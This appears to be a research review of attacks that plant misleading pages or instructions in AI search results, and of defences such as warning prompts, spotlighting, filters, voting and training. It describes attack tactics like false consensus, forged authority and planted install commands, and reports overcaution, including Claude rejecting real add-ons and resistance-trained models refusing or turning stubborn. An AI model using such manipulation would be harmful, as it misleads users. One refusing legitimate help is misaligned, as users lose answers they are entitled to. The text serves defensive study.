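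*Topic-FlipRAG* tested 54 students, half using a clean system and half a manipulated one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for becoming vegetarian was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the manipulated group. For colonising space, it was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the manipulated group. These averages describe views after using the system, so some of the difference could reflect views the students already held, especially with only 27 in each group.

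In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues recorded the opinions of 81 students before and after they asked about Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. Views in the control group hardly changed, while 52% of those who used the manipulated system moved in the attacker's direction.

Another group used the manipulated system and looked for signs of bias. Only 22% correctly named Biden as the target, and 7% named James. The researchers describe the attack as well camouflaged, but about three quarters of the group suspected manipulation in the answers about Biden, though most of them blamed the wrong target. Nobody in that group judged an unmanipulated system, so it is hard to say how many noticed something real and how many found bias because they had been told to look for it.

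## Which defences work without retraining the model?

A developer who builds a search product on another company's model usually can't retrain it, but can still change the prompt's instructions, the pages that reach the model and the steps the model goes through before it answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems and defences against them, sorts the defences by the stage at which they act, from the search itself to tracing a bad answer back to its source.

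Search engines already stop a lot of crude manipulation. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites work by Pei Chen and colleagues in which AI search engines filtered out 98.2% of traditional search spam during retrieval. Tactics aimed at language models still got through, so the other defences have to deal with pages the search engine has already accepted.

### Warning the model

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt, such as xAI's instruction to Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues tested a longer and more general warning on three of their 13 models. They based it on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks. The warning ranked sources in five tiers and required the model to check that websites were genuine and to have two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The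 model also had to treat all retrieved text as potentially hostile and flag planted instructions.

The researchers also ran the attacks inside OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI assistants that comes with its own instructions and tools. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model and attack | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, all six attacks | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
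| – one forged authority | 27.3% | 25.0% | 59.1% |
| – false consensus | 72.7% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| – citation chain | 65.9% | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, all six attacks | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| – one forged authority | 22.7% | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| – false consensus | 34.1% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| – citation chain | 61.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7, all six attacks | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
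| – one forged authority | 25.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| – false consensus | 29.5% | 6.8% | 18.2% |
| – citation chain | 45.5% | 25.0% | 43.2% |

The warning helped all three models, but helped MiniMax much more than Gemini. Successful attacks on Gemini fell by 18, from 83 to 65 out of 264. Eight of those 18 came from hidden claims about the brand, which no longer worked at all. However, the citation chain worked on one more question than before.

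Asking for two or three independent sources is a weak defence against the false-consensus attack, which supplies three pages that look independent. Gemini still recommended the invented brand on more than half of those questions. The attack's success rate fell by more than half on the other two models, which may have judged independence more strictly or relied more on the ranking of sources. The warning combined several pieces of advice, so the test can't separate their effects.

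OpenClaw made Gemini twice as likely to fall for a forged authority, but made the other two models less likely to. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate which part of the framework caused this. They also had to add an instruction to search, because MiniMax searched in only 0.3% of cases with the default settings. An assistant that never searches can't be misled by web pages, but it also can't look up current information such as this year's tax thresholds. A developer should test a defence with the exact model and framework that users will get, and check that the model still searches.

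Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the warning made answers less useful, but another of their tests shows how unhelpful a suspicious model can be. They asked about add-ons, called skills, that would let OpenClaw handle high-stakes tasks such as payroll or trading. With no planted pages in the search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills, which are real. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten usefully. But when the researchers planted three pages praising an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini gave the user the command to install it in all ten cases, and Claude refused every time.

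Claude seems to have responded partly to the stakes. In four versions of the tasks where the assistant only had to read information, such as a summary of flight prices, it no longer rejected OpenClaw, though it still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. The results show that a low attack success rate can hide over-rejection, but they don't measure how much the warning prompt reduces helpfulness, because Claude didn't have it in this test.

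A simpler warning did much worse in SafeSearch, where Dong and colleagues found that a reminder that some websites might be unreliable was largely ineffective. Their models were older, and in this test the application gave them a fixed set of results. A model that can't search again has fewer ways to act on advice to check a claim. The two studies' results could therefore differ because of the wording, the models or the freedom to search.

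### Marking and separating outside text

Other defences try to stop a model from mistaking text on a web page for instructions. *Spotlighting* makes outside text look different from the rest of the context window. The application can put a page between special markers, insert an unusual character between its words, or encode all of it in a form the model can decode. It then uses the system prompt to tell the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Spotlighting can mark every word of a page, not just its edges as a role marker does. The altered text may be harder for the model to read, especially when encoded.

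A stricter design keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. That model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the income limit for this tax credit and compare it with the user's income". A second model, which has no tools, reads the pages and returns the figure. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. In OpenAI's tax-credit example, the instruction to visit an address containing the user's social security number would reach only the second model, which can't visit anything. The design is somewhat less flexible, because a plan written in advance can't easily allow for unexpected content in a page.

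Neither method does much about the campaigner's column on free buses, because the column contains no instruction. Spotlighting tells the model to treat the column as information, but the column's claims can still mislead it. In the separated design, the plan might be to collect arguments about free buses and weigh them. The column can't change that plan, but the final answer still has to depend on what the pages say. If the developer stopped the pages from affecting the answer, the two-year trial couldn't influence it either.

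These defences would have made almost no difference to the recommendations in SearchGEO, because hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without them. They matter more for assistants that can send email or spend money, where one successful attack could do serious harm. Chen and colleagues argue that protection against misleading evidence has to check the evidence itself: where a page came from, whether sources are independent and whether a chain of citations leads to an actual source. They see prompts as a supplement to these checks.

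### Filtering out bad pages

A filter examines each search result before the model sees it. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to remove results it judged unreliable, which cut the attack success rate by roughly half in two search systems. The filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages, mostly ones that weren't well disguised. Better-written pages would probably get past it more often.

When GPT-4.1-mini received the results unfiltered, it gave the attacker's answer in 90.5% of runs. It could recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but it often used the same kind of page when answering a question. Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled disputed questions better when Cattan and colleagues had it name the type of conflict in a separate step. Using an extra model call to judge the sources separately may help more than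 adding another warning.

Dong and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the model received fewer genuine results alongside the planted page. Giving the model more results can therefore provide some protection, though the longer input costs more to process.

Zheng and colleagues tested three existing safeguards and one of their own. They started with 1,000 questions, each with five web pages, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one page per question in two ways. One version used honest generative engine optimisation, which made the structure clearer and the tone more authoritative but kept the same facts. The other added a false claim and supported it with devices such as invented experts and studies. Comparing the two shows whether a defence reacts to false information or just to optimised writing. A quality check on the rewrites and a manual review left 247 questions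 for the test.

Three open models answered the questions. An answer that stated the false claim outright counted as a full success for the attacker, and an answer that hedged the claim or gave it alongside the truth counted as half a success. The accuracy figures come from runs with the original and honestly rewritten pages.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy without an attack |
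|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% | – |
| Granite Guardian | Removes passages it classifies as harmful | 54.0% | −0.2 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | Removes passages it classifies as unsafe | 52.5% | +0.1 points |
| NeMo Self-Check (two models only) | Blocks answers the pages don't support | 51.1% | −3.8 points |
| C-GEO Guard | Removes passages that resemble known manipulation | 29.2% | +0.2 points |

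Granite Guardian and Llama Guard each removed less than 1% of the passages when the false page was present. They screen for things like toxic content, which a calmly written article with a false claim doesn't contain.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Granite Guardian filter could strengthen an attack by removing honest passages that contradict the false claim. With Llama 4 Scout, 74 answers got worse and 57 got better when the filter was used. But it removed only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages in that condition, too few to explain 131 changed answers, so most of the changes were probably variation between runs.

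NeMo Self-Check prompts the model to judge whether the retrieved pages support its draft answer. If the model has copied a false claim from a page, that page supports the answer, so the check can easily approve it. With Qwen 3.5, the check blocked 8 answers when the false page was present and 12 when it was absent. With Llama 4 Scout, it refused 98.4% of answers even without an attack, which lowered the attack success rate to 0.4% but also reduced accuracy. The researchers left this model out of the average.

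Their own filter, C-GEO Guard, is a small embedding model. They trained it on other questions, using false rewrites together with honest rewrites and ordinary text. The chat model itself didn't change. The filter compares each passage's embedding with the average for each of eight kinds of manipulation, such as fake authority, fake citations and invented reviews:

$$\text{score} = \max_k \left(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{c}_k\right)$$

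Here $\mathbf{e}$ stands for the passage and $\mathbf{c}_k$ for the average of manipulation type $k$. A perfect match scores 1, and the filter removes the passage if it scores at least 0.90.

C-GEO Guard had an advantage over the other safeguards because its training examples came from the same process as the test. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the pages with the same instructions, the filter still cut the attack success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%, but accuracy on honestly rewritten pages fell from 86.8% to 82.6%, a larger drop than in the original test. When the attack used independently written instructions, the filter cut the success rate from 50.6% to 34.4%, which is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. Zheng and colleagues planted only one false page per question and didn't test attackers who knew about the filter.

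### Detecting optimised writing

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect pages optimised for AI search, whether or not their content is true. Its test set, GEOFlagBench, has 3,200 texts on health, finance, technology and travel, of which 2,000 were optimised in one of eight ways. The other 1,200 are human-written pages from before October 2022, versions of those pages that an AI polished for grammar, and new AI-written articles on the same material.

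The researchers scored detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that really are optimised) and recall (the share of optimised pages that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked directly, scored 0.776 on this test, barely more than the 0.770 that flagging every page would score. It spotted 98.7% of texts from one automated method but only 3.7% of those that people had optimised by hand. The best existing detector, a classifier based on word frequencies, scored 0.880. But it was far more likely to flag an unoptimised text if an AI had written it, so it was partly detecting AI writing.

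Chu and colleagues reduced this problem by training a detector on pairs of texts. The detector had to score an optimised text at least 2 points higher than the original, but give both versions similar scores if an AI had only polished the text. This raised one detector's F1 from 0.862 to 0.944.

They then applied the pipeline to 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini's search had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 of them, or 8.9%. The detector's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 16 of 360 unoptimised test pages, or 4.4%, and that nearly all of those were AI-written. If it made errors at the same rate on live pages, the true share would be nearer 5%. The flagged share rose from 7.0% among pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% among those modified in 2026, but part of that rise could reflect more AI writing on the web.

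Blocking every flagged page would be a crude defence. It could remove a council's honest report on its bus trial because the council had optimised it, and miss a campaigner's misleading column that hadn't been optimised. A flag is more useful as a reason to check a page's sources. Chu and colleagues graded the links on flagged pages by who published the source and whether a reader could open it, and 69% received the lowest grade. A source with that grade is hard to hold to account or to inspect, but its claims may still be true.

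### Letting each page vote

A different approach is to limit how much any one bad page can affect the answer, since some will get through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called RobustRAG. The application divides the retrieved pages into groups of one or more, and the model answers the question separately from each group. In one version, the application extracts keywords from these answers and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the most common keywords, without seeing the pages again.

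Suppose a user asks when a town began its free-bus trial, and the search returns five pages. The trial began in 2022, but the false pages give 2019. The application keeps a keyword if it appears in at least three of the five answers.

| Pages retrieved | Answers with "2022" | Answers with "2019" | Keyword kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four good, one bad | 4 | 1 | 2022 |
| Two good, three bad | 2 | 3 | 2019 |
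| One good, three with no date, one bad | 1 | 1 | Neither |

In the first case, the bad page can't change the result by repeating its date a hundred times, because the method counts a keyword only once per answer. In the second, the method returns the attacker's answer. The third case shows that pages without the relevant information don't help. Good pages with that information have to outnumber bad ones. Otherwise, Xiang and colleagues say, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the pages alone.

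In the other version, the model predicts each next word separately from each group, and the application combines the probabilities. In a simplified case, suppose each of four good pages gives "2022" a probability of 0.9 and "2019" a probability of 0.1. If one bad page gives "2019" the maximum probability of 1, the totals are 3.6 for "2022" and 1.4 for "2019". With three such bad pages and two good ones, the totals are 1.8 for "2022" and 3.2 for "2019".

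A defence's published results are a best case until attackers who know how it works have tried to get round it. Xiang and colleagues avoid relying on particular attacks by proving a limit for each question:

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions that no allowed attack can make the model get wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

RobustRAG's guarantee covers attacks that put any text in a fixed number of passages, usually one of ten in the main tests, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. Its certified accuracy, the share of questions it provably answers correctly under any attack the guarantee covers, was 38%. Ordinary retrieval scored 69% without an attack and had no certified accuracy. RobustRAG also reduced the success rates of attacks that planted false passages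 or instructions from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are all now old, but the proof depends on the voting procedure and not on a model's ability to spot a lie.

The method didn't reduce accuracy on those questions, but it requires more model calls. If five pages are in separate groups, the model has to produce five answers and then a final one. Larger groups need fewer calls, but one bad page can then spoil its whole group's answer. Separating pages would also make it harder to answer a question that needs facts from several of them, such as which of two films has the older director. Since every answer counts equally, several outdated pages about visitors to the space station could outvote one correct new page.

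Product recommendations might be harder to protect than dates. Three planted pages out of ten might all praise the same invented password manager, while the seven genuine pages each favour a different real one. The invented product would then have the most votes.

### Asking the model what it knows first

Unlike RobustRAG, *Astute RAG* (2024) uses what the model learned in training. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes the method, the model first draws on its training to write one or more short passages about the question, before it receives any retrieved text. The application labels these passages as the model's own and adds them to the retrieved ones. The model then sorts all the passages, combining those that agree, separating those that conflict and discarding irrelevant or unreliable material. It can repeat this step several times. Finally, it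 writes one answer from each group of passages and picks the most reliable.

*Astute RAG* reports better results than competing methods whether the retrieved documents were good or bad. It and RobustRAG are still common baselines. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents a newer defence, compares against both, and against InstructRAG, which requires the model to explain how the documents lead to its answer.

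In the bus conversation, the model would write down its two objections to free fares before reading the column, which would make it harder for the model to drop them without noticing. The two-year trial could still answer the objection about who rides the buses, because the model would compare the trial with a specific claim.

The final choice is a weak point. It depends on how often an answer appears, whether different sources confirm it and how confident the model is. Someone who plants three agreeing pages can fake the first two signs. Confidence is not much safer, because the models in SearchGEO rated their own answers highly after successful attacks. The model's own passages can also contain errors or outdated facts. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was more likely to keep an answer when it was shown that the answer was its own, so writing down a wrong view first might make it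 harder to correct. The method also needs several extra model calls per question.

### Facts, products and opinions

These defences have mostly been tested on questions with a right answer. SearchGEO tested its warning by checking whether models recommended invented products and services. *Counter-GEO-Bench* used false claims with known corrections. Xiang and colleagues used factual questions and short biographies, and *Astute RAG* is about gaps and errors in factual knowledge. GEO-Flag scored its detector on the pages alone, without a chat model's answer.

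SafeSearch came a little closer to testing opinions, because a fifth of its cases used pages meant to bias answers. But Dong and colleagues measured whether a specified bad outcome occurred, not how far a model moved from its prior answer. They counted changes of stance in the separate test where search changed 46 of 1,000 answers to health questions, but they didn't apply the reminder or the filter there. Cattan and colleagues tested their two-step prompt on disputed questions, but not its effect on a model's own stance.

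These defences would probably be weaker against viewpoint capture. A filter trained on fake studies and invented reviews would find little to flag in a sincere opinion column. A vote across pages would favour the most common opinion, even if five columnists disagreed with one good trial. Asking for the model's view first looks more promising because it at least gives the model something to compare with the page, but this is a prediction based on how the method works.

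A researcher could check whether a defence works by repeating the controlled test on strong and weak pages, with each defence on and then off. A good defence would stop the campaigner's column from changing the model's view but still let the two-year trial change it.

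## Can a model be trained to resist bad pages and still learn from good ones?

A company that trains its own models can go further than warnings, filters and votes, and change how the model responds to what it reads. But if the training rewards only resistance to bad pages, a model can score well by distrusting every page.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

The two most resistant models in SearchGEO failed in opposite ways on the questions about OpenClaw add-ons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld useful answers and often rejected the real product even with clean search results, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted every fabricated add-on. If refusing a fabricated add-on counts as a success, each model failed in 10 of its 20 cases, but the attack success rate includes only GPT-5.4-mini's failures. Those failures are more serious, since installing unknown software can do more damage than getting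 an unhelpful answer.

Further tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude's false rejections were tied to OpenClaw, though the samples are tiny. With clean results, Claude made no false rejections in three cases about another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight about ordinary developer tools. The researchers also planted pages about invented add-ons in three software ecosystems, with six tasks in each. Claude accepted none of the 18, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16. GPT-5.4-mini had almost never recommended an invented brand in the main experiment, so its resistance there didn't carry over to add-ons.

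An attack success rate can leave out a lot. Suppose two models each run 1,000 searches in which a page contradicts the model's prior answer. The model's answer is right in 200 of these searches, but in the other 800 it is out of date and the page is right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pages resisted | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Good corrections accepted | 720 of 800 (90%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
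| Wrong final answers | 20 + 80 = 100 (10%) | 20 + 400 = 420 (42%) |

Both models have an attack success rate of 10%, but B gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Making B perfectly resistant would remove only 20 of its 420 errors. In general,

$$\text{total error} = q\,(1-R) + (1-q)\,(1-A)$$

where $q$ is the share of contradicting pages that are wrong, $R$ is the share of those that the model resists, and $A$ is the share of good corrections it accepts. A developer who trains only for $R$ can easily lose more through $A$, especially when most pages are right.

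### Training a model not to take orders from a page

OpenAI's ranking of system, user and tool messages began as a training method. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In one, a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and the model learned to follow it. In the other, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

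For web search, the researchers treated every instruction in a page as a conflict. They took existing examples of a model browsing the web and used an attacking model to insert instructions into the results, such as a request to include a link to a certain website. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce the original answer anyway. It also became more resistant to instructions returned by other tools, which the training examples had not covered. But it did worse than the baseline on two tests of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

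The original answer to this question still has the model rely on the page. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, one search result contains an instruction to email the conversation to an attacker, and another gives a basketball score. The model should ignore the instruction and report the score. Like the marking and separation methods in the previous section, this approach does nothing about the campaigner's column on free buses, because the column contains no instruction.

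A successor from OpenAI has the same limit. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles from system to tool. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that role $i$ allows, the acceptable set becomes

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

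A column that only claims that free buses empty the roads doesn't change the set of allowed responses, because it rules none out. If the rule were applied literally, the model would even follow a page's instruction to recommend free fares, unless a higher-ranked message had excluded that response. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter, because it gives tool messages no authority by default.

Each training task in *IH-Challenge* combines a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, with a short program that checks whether the response complies. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it. The model being trained then gets a reward if it follows the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks state that the password isn't confidential and count a refusal as a failure, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse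 whenever a password appears.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Over-refusal fell on the researchers' own tasks and hardly changed on a separate test. But GPT-5-Mini's win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

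*SecAlign* (2024) separates trusted instructions from data more strictly, using special markers, and the model should obey nothing in the data. Its training set needs no human labels. A program adds a stray instruction to ordinary data, for instance by putting "Do dinosaurs exist?" after the description of a programming task. The preferred response does the programming task, and the rejected one answers the question.

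The model learns from such pairs through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which several of the methods below also use. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, $\pi_0$ is that probability before training, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. What the model learns therefore depends on how the developer chose the pairs.

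*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports results for several newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B. On AgentDojo, a test for assistants that use tools, training cut the success rate of planted instructions against that model from 26.7% to 2.2%, while its score for useful work fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. These figures may not hold against a determined attacker, since *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks that break fine-tuned defences by exploiting the model's architecture. Even a perfect defence against planted instructions would have stopped almost none of SearchGEO's successful attacks, because few of them relied on instructions.

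### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Suppose a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a multiple-choice question. The remark contains no evidence, so the model should answer as if the remark weren't there. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's models on pairs of prompts, one clean and one with such a remark added.

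One of their methods works on the output. The model answers the clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue. No one has to write the correct answers, and the examples never come from an older, weaker model. The other method works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. It minimises

$$\text{loss} = \operatorname*{average}_{t,\,l}\ \left\| h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2$$

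where $h_{t,l}$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ for those of the model before training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

Both methods reduced models' tendency to go along with a user's wrong answer by about the same amount, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The methods differed more on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful help out of a model. After training on outputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 5.7% of jailbreaks but answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After training on activations, it complied with 38.1% and answered 88.3%. The more resistant version was again less helpful, although Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would fix this.

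Applying the method directly to web search would be a mistake. If the clean prompt were the question about free buses and the other prompt added a retrieved page, the model would learn to answer as if it had read nothing. It would resist the campaigner's column, but it would also ignore the two-year trial. Irpan and colleagues warn that even their own models might learn to ignore too much.

A better use would be to pair prompts that contain the same evidence in different forms and train the model to give the same answer to both. One prompt could include a single copy of a press release and the other three rewrites of it. Or one could include a column that opens by repeating the user's question, and the other the same column without that sentence. This might reduce the effect of repetition and of the wording that made pages more convincing in earlier experiments, while still letting the model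 respond to evidence. The study didn't test this. The method also preserves whatever answer the model gives to the clean prompt, even a bad one.

### Training a model to compare the page with what it knows

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, address false pages more directly. Their goal is *situated faithfulness*, the ability to answer correctly whether the supplied text is right or wrong. They measure it as

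$$\text{situated faithfulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy with true pages} + \text{accuracy with false pages}}{2}$$

The researchers had Llama-3-8B write out its reasoning about whether to trust its own answer or the page. When its own answer was wrong, they gave it a true page and asked it to explain why the page was right, which produced the preferred reasoning. They then told it, falsely, that the page was wrong, which produced the rejected reasoning. When its own answer was right, they gave it a false page and reversed the instructions, so the preferred reasoning explained why the page was wrong. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

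In one test question, a false page said that Richard Daley had been mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Before training, the model correctly recalled when he had been mayor of Chicago but still answered "Philadelphia". After training, it noticed the contradiction and answered "Chicago".

The table averages Llama-3-8B's accuracy over six sets of questions. One set used false pages made from mistakes that people had posted on Reddit.

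| Method | True pages | False pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page added to the prompt | 92% | 10% | 51% |
| Prompt to compare the page with its own answer | 80% | 27% | 53% |
| Same comparison after training | 82% | 42% | 62% |

Without any page, the model was right 47% of the time, so 42% with false pages is close to the most it could achieve. The trained model did better with both true and false pages than it had with the same prompt before training. But simply adding the page still gave much higher accuracy when the page was true.

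That matters because half of the pages in the test were false, which is probably far more than in most ordinary searches. If 5% were false, these averages imply an accuracy of about 88% with the simple method and 80% with the trained comparison. The trained comparison is more accurate only if more than about 23% of pages are false. On FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts, the kind for which people most need a search, accuracy with true pages fell from 91% to 70%.

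Llama-3-8B is small and old, and the trade-off could be better in a stronger model. The researchers didn't train GPT-4o, but prompting it to judge the page for itself raised its average score by up to 24 points. A developer could also use the comparison only when a page looked doubtful, if the model could recognise such pages reliably.

### Rewarding both resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built acceptance into the training. They had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several replies, some following a prompt to resist and some a prompt to accept, and each reply started a new branch of the conversation. The researchers scored a reply $y$ by whether its answer was right and by what followed from it:

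$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \,\in\, \text{replies to } y} s(y')$$

Here $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If a reply gives the right answer and leads to two more right answers, it scores 3. The researchers then used DPO to train models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. They used equal numbers of pairs in which resisting was better and pairs in which accepting was better. They also trained some models on only one kind of pair.

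Half of the conversations in the main test were designed to talk a model out of a right answer, and the other half to correct a wrong one.

| Model and training | Resisted a wrong answer | Accepted a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| – resistance only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| – acceptance only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| – both | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25% | 66% | 45% |
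| – resistance only | 65% | 22% | 44% |
| – acceptance only | 21% | 63% | 42% |
| – both | 53% | 59% | 56% |

Training for resistance alone left the larger model almost unable to accept corrections. In one conversation, a model trained this way wrote that only Geoff Hurst had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When the other speaker cited official records of Martin Peters's goal, the model replied that it had been an own goal by a German player. The model trained on both kinds of pair accepted the correction.

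A test of resistance to misinformation alone would have favored the wrong training method. Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims 61% of the time without extra training, 23% after balanced training and 15% after training for resistance alone. The resistance-only version also did badly when the researchers asked, "Are you sure?" It rarely changed its answer, but its accuracy was 44% even before the challenge, compared with 73% for the balanced version, because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer.

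Balanced training made Llama-3.1-70B better at both resisting wrong challenges and accepting correct ones, so it would help that model whatever the mix of the two. It made Mistral-7B slightly worse at accepting corrections. Under the formula for total error, balanced training helps Mistral-7B if more than about 19% of challenges are wrong, while training for resistance alone helps it only if more than about 52% are wrong.

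Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then studied what made a balanced Llama-3.1-8B change its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice in 96% of cases. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia, because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It could work badly for recent news, where the truth may look implausible to a model whose training stopped a year earlier.

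The debates also used short answers that a program could mark as right or wrong. For the bus question, a developer would need pairs of responses in which the preferred one shows the model changing its view after reading the two-year trial but not after reading the column. Someone would have to grade the evidence and decide how a good answer should end when the evidence leaves room for disagreement.

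### Should a model hold firm opinions at all?

OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default, while xAI told Grok 4 to give its own reasoned perspective when a user asks for its preferences. On the bus question, a model following OpenAI's approach would mostly report what the sources say, while one following xAI's would argue for a conclusion and keep to it until it found a good reason to change.

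One argument for firm opinions is that search results are a weak basis for an answer. If a model reports the balance of the pages a search returns, an attacker can alter its answer with three easily made pages. The model's training covered far more text than one search can return, so setting aside its earlier view can mean discarding better evidence than the new pages contain. An opinion with reasons also gives the user something to challenge. If the answer is that free fares mostly attract pedestrians, the user can ask for the evidence, but a neat summary of both sides doesn't show that the search missed the best study. Chen and colleagues expect manipulation to be harder to detect on questions that have no agreed answer, and its effects to build up over repeated conversations.

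The case against such training is that a model's first opinion may not deserve protection from persuasion. It reflects the training data and the company's choices, and the models in Geng and colleagues' survey mostly started on the progressive side. A chatbot can also repeat a stubbornly held view to millions of people, far more than one person would usually influence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that making models resistant to persuasion could make them "stubborn" and harder to control. They also point out that researchers haven't settled whether language models have beliefs, so a model may say it has changed its mind without having done so. If an opinion depends on how the user worded the question, defending it firmly would give a false impression of conviction.

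The objection is strongest on questions of value and much weaker on questions of fact. A town's residents have to decide how much they care about cheap travel compared with frequent buses, and a model has no special authority to decide for them. But whether free fares reduced car traffic in a particular trial doesn't depend on how many columnists think so, and a model that gives a column as much space as the trial misreports the evidence. A sensible policy would be for models to hold firmly to well-supported factual judgements and be open about the values behind any recommendation.

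A developer could therefore use much of the same training data whichever side they take. Either way, the preferred response to the column would point out that it gives no figures, and the preferred response to the trial would accept that car traffic fell. The main difference would be whether the response ends by recommending free fares or by telling the user which priorities would favour them.
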